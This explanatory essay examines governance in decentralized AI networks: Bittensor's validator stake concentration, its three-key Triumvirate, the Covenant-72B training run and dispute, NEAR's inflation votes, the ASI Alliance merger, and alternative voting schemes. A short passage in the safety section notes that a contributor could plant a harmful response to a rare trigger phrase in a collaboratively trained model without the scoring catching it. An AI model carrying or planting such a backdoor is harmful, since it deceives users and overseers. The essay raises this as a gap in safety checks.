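The cap is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. Only Gita gave 0.9, and she holds less than half the stake. She and Hugo together hold 75 per cent and both gave at least 0.4, so the cap is 0.4. The miner's stake-weighted total is 0.375. If Gita had 55 per cent of the stake, Hugo 25 and Iris 20, Gita's 0.9 would become the cap and the total would rise to 0.655. The formula therefore protects a subnet from a dishonest minority but not from a validator that holds a majority of the stake.

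Lui and Sun studied 64 subnets and 121,567 wallets, or accounts, between March 2023 and February 2025. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of the wallets together held a majority of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent held 90 per cent of it. That figure somewhat overstates the inequality, because most wallets belonged to miners, who can work without a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held 66 per cent in the median subnet.

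Stake also predicted earnings much better than performance did. The correlation between a miner's stake and rewards was roughly 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 means that two quantities rise in step and 0 means that they have no such relation. The correlation between performance and rewards was only 0.1 to 0.3. The performance measure was how far validators agreed in trusting a miner's work, so excellent but unusual work might have scored badly.

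Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI. Their data end the day before a major change in how Bittensor pays subnets. They also found that older and larger subnets were less concentrated, which gives some support to the expectation that power will spread as the network grows. Their preferred remedy is to ignore any stake above a certain size in a single wallet. They calculate that about 20 per cent of wallets would then be needed for a majority, though a large holder could avoid the limit by splitting tokens among many wallets.

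### Who can change the formula

The network also has to divide new TAO among the subnets, and it has done so in four ways.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | The judgment of the 64 largest validators |
| From February 2025 | The price of the subnet's own token |
| From December 2025 | The TAO people staked in the subnet, minus what they withdrew |
| From July 2026 | The average price of the subnet's token, with a penalty for destroying miners' rewards |

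Under the last three formulas, a market makes the daily decisions, so no central group has to pick the best subnet. But every change of formula moved income from some subnets to others, and only a few people can install a new formula. Bittensor's roadmap from early 2026 described the project as "operationally centralized". The Opentensor Foundation, which created the network, controlled the machines that produced its blocks. It had also appointed the Triumvirate, three developers who share a multisig. Any two of them could use "sudo", a privileged command that can replace the blockchain's software.

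Bittensor's largest validators once formed a senate that could vote, but the project has removed it. *Governance*, a page of Bittensor's documentation from mid-2026, states that "there is no on-chain voting today."

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services, reported by contrast that Steeves became an ordinary participant in February 2026 and that no central body could override on-chain governance any longer. It also reported that in April the Foundation gave nine code repositories to a new organization, Latent 11. But owning a repository doesn't give anyone the power to install its contents on the network. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)* and *Runtime 448 (proposed)*, notices for upgrades in July and August, both say the new software would run once the Triumvirate had signed.

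### The theft of July 2024

Central control was useful when a thief stole tokens on 2 July 2024. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), somebody had uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software kit to a website where programmers download code. Anyone who installed it in the last week of May and then moved or staked tokens sent their secret keys to the thief.

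The thief began emptying wallets at 7:06 pm. The Foundation noticed unusual transfers twenty minutes later, and at 7:41 it put the block-producing machines behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. By then the thief had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. The Foundation stopped the chain in 35 minutes, while Arbitrum's council took more than two days to freeze the Kelp thief's ether.

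The halt protected people whose keys the thief had stolen but not yet used. It also stopped everyone else from moving their money, and the chain was still closed about a day and a half later. Holders didn't vote on closing it or on when to reopen it. The Foundation published an explanation within two days, which is faster than many companies do. The thief had exploited another kind of centralization, the trust so many users placed in a single official package, rather than a flaw in the blockchain.

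### Covenant-72B: dispersed training that worked

In March 2026 Covenant AI, a company that ran three Bittensor subnets, produced the best technical result in decentralized AI so far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least 70 participants trained a language model together over ordinary internet connections. Participants didn't need Covenant's permission to join, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy.

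Training normally requires thousands of chips in one building because they exchange results after every step. In this run, each participant trained alone for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then shared only the most important changes to the model. Compression made these messages more than 146 times smaller. Sharing them took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time working.

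Strangers might submit useless or copied work, so a validator tested samples by measuring how much a participant's changes improved the model's text predictions. Each participant had assigned data to train on, and anyone whose changes helped more with other data than with their own got a negative score. The system also scaled every contribution so no single one could dominate. On average, it accepted work from about 17 participants per round.

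| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Training text | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 65.5% | 82.9% |
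| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens here are fragments of text. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 after training on much less text. This is a real achievement, and it disproves the claim that open participation could never produce a decent large model.

But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and it wasn't the best model even then. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU that March, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4. The leading labs no longer publish the sizes of their best models, but Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so that model took about 80 times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant's result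 weakens the claim that large models need a single data center, but it doesn't show that a scattered network can train a frontier model.

Work on larger models continued after Covenant left Bittensor. In May 2026 another subnet, Chutes, demonstrated that it could train a 176-billion-parameter model, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. The demonstration used only four internet-connected machines, so it tested the method more than open participation.

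Decision-making in Covenant's project was also much more centralized than its computing. The company's researchers chose the model's design, data and training schedule, and did the final tuning themselves. Participants supplied computing power in exchange for tokens and could leave if they disliked the plan. Their files passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

### Covenant's accusations against Steeves

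Covenant announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the three-person Triumvirate "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves controlled it and deployed changes whenever he liked. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own community channels, withdrawing support for its subnet infrastructure, and selling large amounts of tokens during their disagreements to put pressure on the company.

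TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. BlockEden.xyz put the low at about $253 and reported that Covenant itself had sold roughly 37,000 TAO, about ten days' worth of newly issued tokens. We can't tell from the price whether investors lost faith in Bittensor's decentralization, worried about losing its best-known team, or sold because Covenant was selling.

In his first public replies, Steeves did not address the accusations. He wrote that the departure would lead to subnets that run without a leader, and that Bittensor would invent a form of ownership based on locked tokens. Some users criticized Covenant for leaving without warning its own community. Steeves relaunched Covenant's main subnet within about a week, according to macrozack in *From crisis to conviction*, a newsletter friendly to Bittensor.

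The blockchain's public record can settle part of this dispute. It can show when payments to the three subnets fell, whether a privileged command came just before, which keys approved that command, and when particular accounts sold tokens. It cannot show who owned an anonymous account, why its owner sold, or whether Steeves told the other key holders what to sign. A second key holder's signature would look the same whether that person had agreed after careful thought or simply obeyed. The record also doesn't cover the quarrel over moderation, which took place outside the blockchain.

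Lower payments to Covenant's subnets would not prove that anyone had suspended those payments. At the time, a subnet's share depended on how much TAO flowed in and out of it, so a large holder who pulled out of Covenant's subnets could have reduced their payments without any special authority. Validators could also destroy a subnet's rewards through their scores, as they had done before to punish owners they considered dishonest. An investigator would have to compare the transactions with the formula in force that day to tell these explanations apart.

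TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarizes a June 2026 essay in which Steeves conceded that Bittensor was not yet decentralized in the way Bitcoin is, and that he set its direction with a small group of trusted engineers. These concessions support Dare's view of who had effective control, but not the charge that Steeves used that control to punish Covenant.

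Covenant could leave with its skills and its model, whose weights it had published under a license that lets anyone use them. But people who had bought tokens in its subnets could leave only by selling them after the news was out.

### Locking tokens to control a subnet

Steeves's new form of ownership is called Conviction. Each subnet has its own token, and holders can lock these tokens in support of whoever they think should run it. Under the April proposal, anyone could challenge for ownership of a subnet, and every 30 days it would go to the person with the most conviction, a score that depends on time and the number of tokens locked.

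Token locks started working in May, but the project kept subnet takeovers disabled until it had tested the locks. TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* counted 3.63 million locked tokens across nine subnets, of which subnet owners had locked 3.24 million. In July the Triumvirate's upgrade introduced ownership based on conviction. A challenger now needs a conviction score equal to 18 per cent of the eligible tokens to take over a subnet.

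Suppose a subnet has one million eligible tokens. At the rates announced in May, a lock takes about 90 days to gain half its full weight. A challenger who permanently locks 360,000 tokens would therefore reach the 180,000-token threshold after about 90 days. An owner who anticipates the challenge can lock tokens too, and Bittensor's *v431 upgrade* says locks supporting the current owner count in full immediately.

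This is a much better defense against sudden takeovers than Compound had, because nobody can arrive with half a million votes in the last half hour. Capturing a subnet could still be worthwhile, since the new owner would set the AI task and could keep up to a third of the payments. At a town hall in April, one participant worried that disgruntled miners might depose an owner. The opposite danger is that a bad owner with plenty of tokens becomes very hard to remove, because owners' locks count immediately.

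Conviction does little to address Dare's main complaint, which was about control of the whole network. The Triumvirate had to enable takeovers, and it can also change their terms. In August, one upgrade made takeovers cheaper and a later one made them more expensive again. The correction was probably sensible, but no subnet's token holders voted on it.

### The planned council system

Steeves also promised on-chain governance for the whole network. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes how a change to the software would pass.

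| Stage | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Up to 20 appointed proposers | One of them submits the change |
| First vote | The three-member Triumvirate | Two must approve it within seven days |
| Review | Up to 16 top validators and 16 top subnet owners | It takes effect after one to two days unless at least 51 per cent vote against it |

The reviewers can also put a change into effect immediately if 75 per cent of them approve. Their seats would be reassigned every 60 days, based on validators' stake and the price of owners' subnet tokens.

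This review would be a weak check on the Triumvirate. It has no quorum, so a change passes even if nobody votes. With 32 reviewers, 17 would have to vote against a change within two days to stop it, so the change would go through if 16 objected and the other 16 didn't vote. Reviewers can't propose an alternative unless they are also appointed proposers.

Ordinary TAO holders would have no vote, but many could influence who gets the validators' seats. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that 48.7 per cent of all TAO ever issued was staked on the root network, where validators compete for support across all subnets.

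The plan has also lost an important safeguard. The early 2026 roadmap would have let the validators and the subnet owners each replace one member of the Triumvirate every six months. In the August version, replacing a member requires the same procedure as any other change. Every change needs approval from two of the three members, so any two could block their own removal indefinitely.

The project kept announcing dates for the new system, but none of the available upgrade records shows its launch:

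- Steeves first aimed for decentralized governance before the end of 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*.
- In May he promised it for the summer, along with the Foundation's eventual dissolution, as TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported.
- On 11 June Taostats' *Governance* (2026) said the code was unfinished. Eight days later Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), a draft of the project's documentation, gave 24 June as the day it had gone live.
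- The August plan said it was not yet running on the main network, and the list of upgrades on 11 November still had no entry for its launch.

By November, token holders could lock their tokens and challenge for subnets, but the three key holders still had the power to change everything else. In June, Steeves had given himself another eighteen months, until December 2027, to complete decentralization.

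### Centralize first, decentralize later

Steeves defends this delay by arguing that a network that decentralizes too early gets stuck with mediocre rules. He also argues that AI changes too fast for democratic decisions, and that Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, controlled it for its first two and a half years. He plans to give up the keys once the incentives work well. He points out that Bittensor gave no tokens to insiders before launch and has always let anyone take part.

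This argument has some merit. The Foundation stopped the 2024 theft in minutes, and the project repeatedly repaired flaws in its payment formulas during 2026. If every repair had taken seven weeks, as at Arbitrum, people would have had much longer to profit from those flaws. It is also reasonable to fix a bad formula before giving control to the people who profit from it, because they may never agree to change it.

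The comparison with Bitcoin is less convincing. Satoshi had no multisig that could replace the software on everyone's computers, so users had to choose to install each new version. Bitcoin was also worth very little for most of the time Satoshi led it, whereas TAO was worth more than $2 billion during the Covenant dispute. And Bittensor has already had about five years to hand over control, twice as long as Satoshi needed.

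Satoshi also left without deciding who deserved a say afterwards, whereas Steeves plans to exclude some teams before the network decentralizes because he thinks they only extract money from it. In his essay, he described some critics of his updates as bad actors who use decentralization as a shield, and said he did not listen to them. He may be right about many of them. But he also decides which critics are dishonest, which teams remain, and when the network is ready to govern itself, and a founder who never wanted to give up power could make the same argument for keeping it.

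A promise like this becomes credible when it has a deadline that somebody else can enforce. The key holders could, for example, install software that ends their authority on a fixed date unless a large majority of token holders votes to extend it. Bittensor has nothing comparable, so the best evidence that the promise was credible will be whether the keys are gone by December 2027.

Steeves wants the finished network to be impossible for any group to control and its basic rules to be unchangeable. That would protect builders from another dispute like Covenant's. But even if the handover happens on schedule, no central team will be left to stop the network in an emergency, and its models will be more capable by then if the network succeeds.

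### Who checks whether a model is safe

Bittensor's network-wide rules reward performance, but each subnet defines what counts as performance. In Covenant's run, the validator checked whether contributions improved the model's predictions and whether participants had done their own work. Lidin and colleagues then tested the model on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Their main results don't include a test of whether the model would help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

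The scoring method might not catch a malicious contributor, either. A change might score well if it improved the model's predictions overall while teaching it a harmful response to a rare phrase. Limiting the size of each contribution makes this harder but does not detect the harmful response.

No group in the planned governance system is responsible for judging whether a model is safe. The early 2026 roadmap's section on "subnet policing" is about owners who cheat to collect tokens, for instance by secretly mining on their own subnets. An owner could make safety testing part of a subnet's task, or create a subnet that pays miners to find dangerous behavior. But owners earn more when people buy their tokens, so they have a reason to do this only if investors or customers care about safety.

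In April 2026, the company Venice disclosed that it had tuned a model called Uncensored 1.2 on a Bittensor subnet. Steeves welcomed the news, according to macrozack. No body on the network was responsible for checking whether the model was harmful. It may be harmless, and many adults want an assistant that refuses fewer requests.

The Triumvirate could cut off a dangerous subnet's payments today if two of its members agreed. Under the planned system, the same decision could take effect within hours if the Triumvirate acted quickly and 75 per cent of the reviewers approved. That is fast enough to stop a long training run that depends on the payments, but it would not withdraw a model like Covenant-72B, whose weights are already public.

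## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and NEAR: votes in two AI token projects

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which Goertzel helped found, and NEAR, which Polosukhin helped found, both hold votes, whereas Bittensor's token holders have no vote on its software. Most votes on record are about the tokens: whether to merge them, how many new ones to create and who should get them.

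### The Alliance's merger

In March 2024, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol agreed to combine their crypto tokens into one called ASI. Fetch.ai makes AI agents, SingularityNET runs a market for AI services, and Ocean Protocol lets people sell access to data. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would be renamed ASI, and its holders would keep the same number of tokens. Holders of the other two tokens would get about 433 ASI for every 1,000 tokens.

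According to CoinGape, Fetch.ai's holders voted 99.8 per cent in favour of the merger, in what the company called its network's largest vote by participation. Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) reported that SingularityNET's holders had approved it too. It gave no turnout for either vote, so the near-unanimous result could reflect broad support or a small group of enthusiasts. It also mentioned no vote by Ocean's holders. Ocean's founder, Bruce Pon, said he was glad that "the Fetch and SingularityNET communities" had approved the deal.

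The founders had announced the partners and the new token before anyone voted, so holders were accepting or rejecting a finished plan. Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, became the Alliance's chairman and Goertzel its chief executive. Nothing in the announcement suggests that token holders chose either of them.

The merger also left the projects more separate than its name implied. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, the projects never created a new token. They renamed FET instead, and most exchanges kept listing it as FET. Token holders did not have to convert, and each project's foundation kept its own governance, so each could still act alone even though all three now depended on the price of one token.

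### Ocean's exit and the disputed tokens

On 9 October 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its appointed directors and resigned from the Alliance, "effective immediately". The Block reported this as the foundation's decision and mentioned no token vote. The foundation said it wanted its own funding and token policy, and promised to use some of its future profits to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens.

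That promise helped only people who still had OCEAN. Holders had already converted about 81 per cent of the supply into FET. The other 270 million OCEAN belonged to 37,334 addresses, whose owners could stay out of the merger and still trade their tokens on several large exchanges. Those who had converted could return to OCEAN only by buying it at the market price.

A dispute then arose over tokens that Ocean itself had converted. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain transfers, said Ocean had converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET. By 14 October, nearly 270 million of these FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to Binance or to a dealer that arranges private sales. Unchained reported that Sheikh accused Ocean of unauthorized and opaque transfers. He offered $250,000 for information about the multisig behind OceanDAO, Ocean's community organization.

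If Bubblemaps attributed the accounts correctly, Ocean was responsible for more than half of the OCEAN that had been converted. The terms announced after the 2024 votes set exchange rates but did not limit how much a foundation could convert or how fast it could sell. Such a limit would have protected FET holders far better than the vote did.

Ocean, however, said it had left because Fetch.ai pressured it to convert tokens, according to Forkast. Both sides could be partly right, since a foundation might resent being pushed to convert and still sell the tokens it received.

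The public record shows the conversions and the transfers to Binance. It doesn't prove that Binance sold the tokens for Ocean, or show whether they were Ocean's to sell or belonged to the community. The reward suggests that the chairman of an alliance for open and democratic AI didn't know who held a partner's keys, since he was offering $250,000 to find out.

### NEAR's failed vote

NEAR creates new tokens every year, mainly to pay validators and the people who stake with them. At 5 per cent a year, someone who owns 1 per cent of all NEAR and doesn't stake it owns about 0.95 per cent a year later. In June 2025, two projects built on NEAR, HOT DAO and LiNEAR, proposed to halve the maximum rate to 2.5 per cent.

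HOT DAO's *Reduce Inflation for NEAR Protocol* (2025) argued that NEAR was creating over 60 million tokens a year, while transaction fees destroyed only about 0.1 per cent of the supply. Under the proposal, stakers' returns would fall from about 9 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Because NEAR's system for token votes wasn't ready, validators would decide whether to adopt it, each with voting power equal to the tokens staked with it.

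Many replies were hostile. One validator operator wrote that losing half the income would make the business unprofitable. Another user feared that stakers would sell, which would lower the price and scare others into selling. Chorus One, a company that runs validators on many networks, preferred smaller steps with measurable goals. One critic noticed that the main voting page showed only the votes in favour, which made the result look unanimous.

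The proposal needed 66.67 per cent approval, according to NEAR's guide, and failed. The Defiant's *NEAR Cuts Inflation Rate by Half Despite Failed Community Vote* (2025) said 89 validators, representing "45.06% of participants", had voted yes. NEAR Foundation's *Supporting Community Proposals to Upgrade NEAR Tokenomics* (2025) claimed 91 per cent support among those able to vote. DL News' *Near blockchain’s $2.8bn token economy faces inflation showdown* reported that the vote missed its quorum. These figures are consistent with each other if 45.06 per cent was a share of all staked tokens.

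| | Share of all staked NEAR |
|---|---|
| Yes | 45.1% |
| No | About 4.5% |
| Did not vote | About 50.5% |
| Yes votes needed | 66.7% |

On this reading, the proposal would have failed even if everyone who voted had voted yes. The foundation explained that many validators run by exchanges and investment funds had stayed out of the vote for compliance reasons. After what exchanges did at Steem, their restraint was welcome, but under the threshold, not voting had the same effect as voting no.

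### The release that followed

HOT DAO's proposal said that if it was rejected, the community could discuss changes or alternatives. In October, NEAR's core developers instead put the same cut into version 2.9.0 of the network's software. Near One's *Enhancing NEAR Tokenomics* (2025) announced that the cut would take effect once block-producing validators with 80 per cent of the stake had installed that version. Around 23 October, 67 block producers with 68.41 per cent of the stake had installed it and 33 had not, according to Coinspeaker's *NEAR Inflation Halving Voting Starts, 12% Missing for Approval*. On 30 October, the NEAR team announced that the upgrade was complete.

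Chorus One refused to install the release and urged other validators to do the same. It said it now objected to the "dangerous precedent" of developers pushing through a change that a vote had rejected, rather than to the cut itself. It warned that the core team could impose decisions this way if validators weren't careful about what they installed.

Bowen Wang, NEAR's chief technology officer, replied that every upgrade since the network's launch had worked this way, and that 80 per cent was a higher threshold than the one the proposal had missed. Blockworks' *NEAR’s inflation reduction vote fails pass threshold* estimated that NEAR was issuing about $140 million of tokens a year to secure a network with $157 million in deposits. It quoted Louis Thomazeau of the fund L1D, who called the inflation cut "common sense". Blockworks still thought NEAR should accept the failed vote if it wanted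 people to regard its governance as legitimate.

Wang's point is serious because validators with just over a fifth of the stake could have blocked the release, and people who staked with a validator could move to one that shared their view. Nobody had such a choice when Bittensor's three key holders signed an upgrade.

But installing new software is weaker evidence of support than voting for a change. Validators with about half of the stake had voted in the summer. Even if all of them installed the release, including those who had voted no, validators with roughly another 30 per cent of the stake must have installed it without having voted. (The figure is approximate because stakes move and the two counts covered slightly different groups.) Some of these validators may have liked the cut all along. Others may install whatever the developers publish, which was Chorus One's worry.

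By then, the developers could also have put the cut to a vote in House of Stake, NEAR's token-voting system. In June, the stated reason for asking validators was that House of Stake didn't exist yet, but by 21 October the foundation was inviting people to vote in it. House of Stake considered only the compensation for the cut, which included 150 NEAR per quarter (about $315 at the time) for each of the 100 smallest validators. *HSP-002* (2025), the proposal for these payments, stated that the cut itself was going ahead "outside of the House of Stake proposal process".

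### How House of Stake works

To vote in House of Stake, people lock up tokens and receive voting units called veNEAR. A longer lock gives more votes. *HSP-XXX* (2026), a January draft of the voting rules by Hack Humanity, a contractor to the NEAR Foundation, sets out the steps a proposal follows.

| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion and format check | Editors whom the head of governance appoints | At least 7 days |
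| Screening | A committee, whose rejection is final | 7 days |
| Vote | veNEAR holders | 14 days |
| Review | A Security Council, which can veto | 14 days |
| Execution | Directors of the House of Stake Foundation | No fixed time |

Token holders control only the vote. An ordinary proposal needs a majority and a quorum of 1,000 veNEAR. If one locked token gives roughly one vote, that is about $3,700 worth of tokens at the price in early November 2026, so the quorum offers almost no protection. But to overturn an emergency action by the Security Council, token holders need three-quarters of all veNEAR to take part in the vote.

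The proposed constitution, Hack Humanity's *HSP-008* (2026), lets the directors refuse to carry out a successful vote if the decision would be unlawful or would seriously harm the interests of the foundation, the network or the wider group of projects around it. It doesn't clearly require them to publish their reasons, and one forum user asked for a firmer rule. It also states that the foundation owes token holders no duties.

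Some of this has a good legal argument behind it. Directors of a registered foundation can't promise to obey every vote, because a vote might require them to break the law. Courts can also hold a foundation responsible instead of individual voters. But "interests" is broad enough that directors could use it to reject almost any decision they disliked.

Few people have taken part. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens, and 139 of them had delegated their votes. House of Stake reported that some delegates had gained substantial voting power even though they abstained or rarely voted. It suspended its scheme for officially endorsed delegates because only 56 addresses had chosen one.

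### The 2026 vote

In November 2026, House of Stake's voters approved a second cut, HSP-029, with 99.96 per cent support. It would lower the maximum issuance rate from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent over 24 months, and NEAR would create 11.8 million fewer tokens over two years. The vote didn't itself change the rate, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%*. On 6 November the proposal still needed the Security Council's review and ratification, then a three-month grace period, and then adoption by validators.

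In Buterin's terms this vote is advisory, because the change takes effect only if validators choose to install the software. That protects the network against a hasty or purchased decision, but it also lets validators block a new rate that would reduce their income.

In 2025, a forum user alleged that the first cut was timed so that the foundation's partners could vote it through before House of Stake opened, because House of Stake would never have passed it. The House of Stake vote weakens that suspicion, since its voters wanted to cut further. But they are a small, self-selected group, so their vote is weak evidence of what most holders want.

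House of Stake has put token holders' approval before the software release. This is an improvement on 2025, when the developers went ahead with a proposal that validators had rejected. Whether House of Stake limits the developers will become clear only when its voters reject something the developers want.

### What AI token holders vote about

House of Stake's other proposals have been similar. In July 2026 its voters ended a rebate that gave the owners of smart contracts 30 per cent of the fees their contracts generated, according to The Defiant's *NEAR Governance Votes to Scrap Developer Gas Rebate*. They also approved taking over the assets of an older community trust. Another proposal, described in *House of Stake to Vote on First Emissions-Backed Infrastructure Program*, was to pay operators of NEAR's signing machines out of newly created tokens.

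None of these votes concerned how an AI model should behave, when to release one or what safety tests it must pass. No binding vote on these questions appears in House of Stake's published mandates and draft rules, in the forum proposals described here, or in the announcements of the Alliance's merger. House of Stake had numbered at least 29 proposals by November 2026, so one not described here could be an exception.

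Under House of Stake's mandates, a holder's proposal to forbid some use of NEAR's AI would probably never reach a vote. The first mandate, from 2025, let House of Stake consider fees on NEAR's AI products but listed full technical governance of NEAR AI among the things to avoid. The stated reason was that House of Stake lacked the expertise and that the products were "extraordinarily complex". The narrower 2026 mandate limits House of Stake to economic policy and requires the screening committee to enforce that limit strictly.

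House of Stake's mission statement has changed in the same direction. The original called for decentralized governance of "the user-owned Internet and humanity-enhancing AI". The new wording mentions only token holders' participation and the best interest of NEAR's ecosystem. In *HSP-011*, which proposed the new wording, defenders of the change said they weren't reducing their ambitions and wanted House of Stake to stay aligned with NEAR's changing goals.

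The narrow mandate is sensible, because the owners of a few hundred addresses, with no particular knowledge of AI, would make a poor safety board, and a large holder could easily dominate it. But the mandate leaves decisions about the models with the people who build them, the arrangement user-owned AI was supposed to replace.

The Alliance has even less of a record. Goertzel said in DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* that ASI:Chain would have timelocks and validators chosen by token holders, to prevent malicious changes. But the chain was still on a test network for developers, according to Forkast, so nobody had yet relied on these protections to govern a powerful AI.

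Token holders may keep voting about money even after such systems exist, because any holder can quickly work out what a cut in issuance is worth to them. A safety rule is much harder to judge and may reduce a model's income, and many of the people it protects own no tokens and so cannot vote.

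## Alternatives to one token, one vote

Most of the failures so far happened under token-weighted voting. Supporters of decentralization can therefore blame this crude way of counting votes and argue that a better rule would produce better results. Their argument is worth taking seriously because some projects have used other rules with real money for years.

### Quadratic voting and locked tokens

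Quadratic voting makes each extra vote more expensive than the last. One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, so the number of votes an account can cast is the square root of its tokens. If one holder with 10,000 tokens opposes a hundred members with 100 tokens each, the holder has 100 votes and the members have 1,000 in total.

| | Tokens | Ordinary votes | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
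| The hundred members | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The whale, using one account | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| The whale, using 10,000 accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose a whale votes against 100 holders who have equal balances and together own as many tokens as it does. Under one token, one vote, the result is a tie. Under quadratic voting, where an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, the whale loses by ten to one. But if it splits its tokens evenly over 10,000 accounts, it wins by ten to one. So without a reliable way to tell people apart, quadratic voting can give a dishonest whale more power than one token, one vote would. *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* (Halaburda, 2025) also says that the method works only if each person keeps to a single account.

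Quadratic voting is easiest to use where everyone already knows who the voters are. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank more than a hundred bills that needed money. Each lawmaker got 100 credits, and because the lawmakers were all known, nobody could get more by voting under fake identities. A bill on equal pay came first.

Gitcoin, which uses a related formula to divide a matching fund among projects that people donate to, has had a harder time. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total, so 100 people giving $1 each count for 10,000, while one person giving $100 counts for 100. A donor who poses as 100 people can therefore multiply a project's claim on the fund by 100. To prevent this, Gitcoin had to build a system that scores how likely an account is to belong to a real, separate person, which gives considerable power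 to whoever designs the scoring.

Another approach is to give more votes to people who commit their tokens for longer. On Curve, 1,000 tokens locked for four years carry 1,000 votes, the same tokens locked for one year carry 250, and the number of votes falls as the lock nears its end. Locking makes it impossible to acquire tokens, vote and quickly dispose of them, and Bittensor's token locks use the same idea. But Curve's locks also gave rise to an intermediary, Convex, which ended up with about half the votes. Buterin had noted that open bribery was rarer than his theory predicted, but from 2021 other projects routinely and openly paid holders of Convex's token to direct Curve's rewards their way, through a marketplace built for the purpose.

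### Optimism's chamber of citizens

Optimism, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, tried to give people votes that did not depend on how many tokens they held. It set up a Citizens' House alongside its token holders. Each member has one vote and a badge that they cannot sell, so someone who bought every token on the market would still not control the House. The House's main job was to reward useful work after it was done, and it later also received a veto over software upgrades.

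In the funding round that ended in January 2024, fewer than 150 badge holders divided 30 million of Optimism's tokens, worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects, far more than a volunteer could examine properly. In the next round, Optimism asked members to choose measures of usefulness, such as how many people used a program, and used a formula to apply them to the projects.

It is difficult to decide who should belong to such a chamber. The Optimism Foundation picked the first citizens and let them help nominate others, which produces sensible people who tend to know one another. A new selection method doesn't necessarily bring in new opinions. In 2025 Optimism tested other methods by inviting guest voters. *Governance Review #55* (Gonzalez, 2025) reports that the researchers expected four distinct groups of participants and found only two. One of them, a group of 114 people, closely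 resembled the existing citizens.

Of these rules, a chamber that represents people rather than tokens does the most to address the problem of token voters ignoring everyone else. It relies on a foundation to decide who can vote in it, so its independence depends on whether the foundation could remove citizens who voted against its wishes.

### Leaving with a share of the treasury

A different remedy leaves the voting rule alone and lets outvoted members withdraw their money. The DAO's split function, which a thief later exploited, was an early version. Suppose an attacker buys 51 per cent of the votes in a DAO with a $10 million treasury and proposes to take everything. If the other members can leave first with their 49 per cent, the attacker gets only the $5.1 million that its own tokens already entitled it to. The attacker then has little reason to attack, provided that the other members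 notice in time.

The largest test of this right was at Nouns DAO. It sells one unique cartoon character a day, each carrying one vote, and puts the proceeds into a treasury that members spend on art, charity and publicity. Under a rule adopted in 2023, if the owners of 20 per cent of the characters wanted to leave, they could form a new DAO with a proportional share of the funds and then withdraw the money.

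In September 2023 the owners of 472 characters, more than half of those eligible, left the DAO and took about $27 million with them. Some were unhappy with how the DAO spent its money. Others had bought characters because each cost less than the share of the treasury its owner could take when leaving. If a buyer pays 28 ether for a character and leaves with 35, they make 7 ether, whatever they think of the DAO.

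Nouns let members leave more freely than almost any other project in this record, since they didn't have to abandon their funds or persuade an exchange to list a new coin. But this also let people with no interest in the project dismantle much of it. That is tolerable for an art fund, but it would be alarming for an organization that had to pay for years of safety work. This protection for departing members also depends on having something to divide, and a model that both sides can copy is not divided when some members leave.

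### Decisions by prediction market

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has mostly replaced votes with bets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this system, called futarchy, in 2000. For each proposal, people trade the project's token in two temporary markets. Trades in the first count only if the proposal passes, trades in the second count only if it fails, and MetaDAO cancels the rest. If the token averages $10.60 in the first market and $10.10 in the second, traders think the proposal would make the project more valuable, so it passes.

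The attraction of governing by market is that careless traders lose money to better-informed ones, whereas careless voters lose nothing. If an attacker bids up the "pass" price for a harmful proposal, every other trader has a reason to sell at the inflated price. In early 2024, an investor proposed buying 1,500 new tokens from MetaDAO for $50,000, well below the market price, and the proposal failed in MetaDAO's markets.

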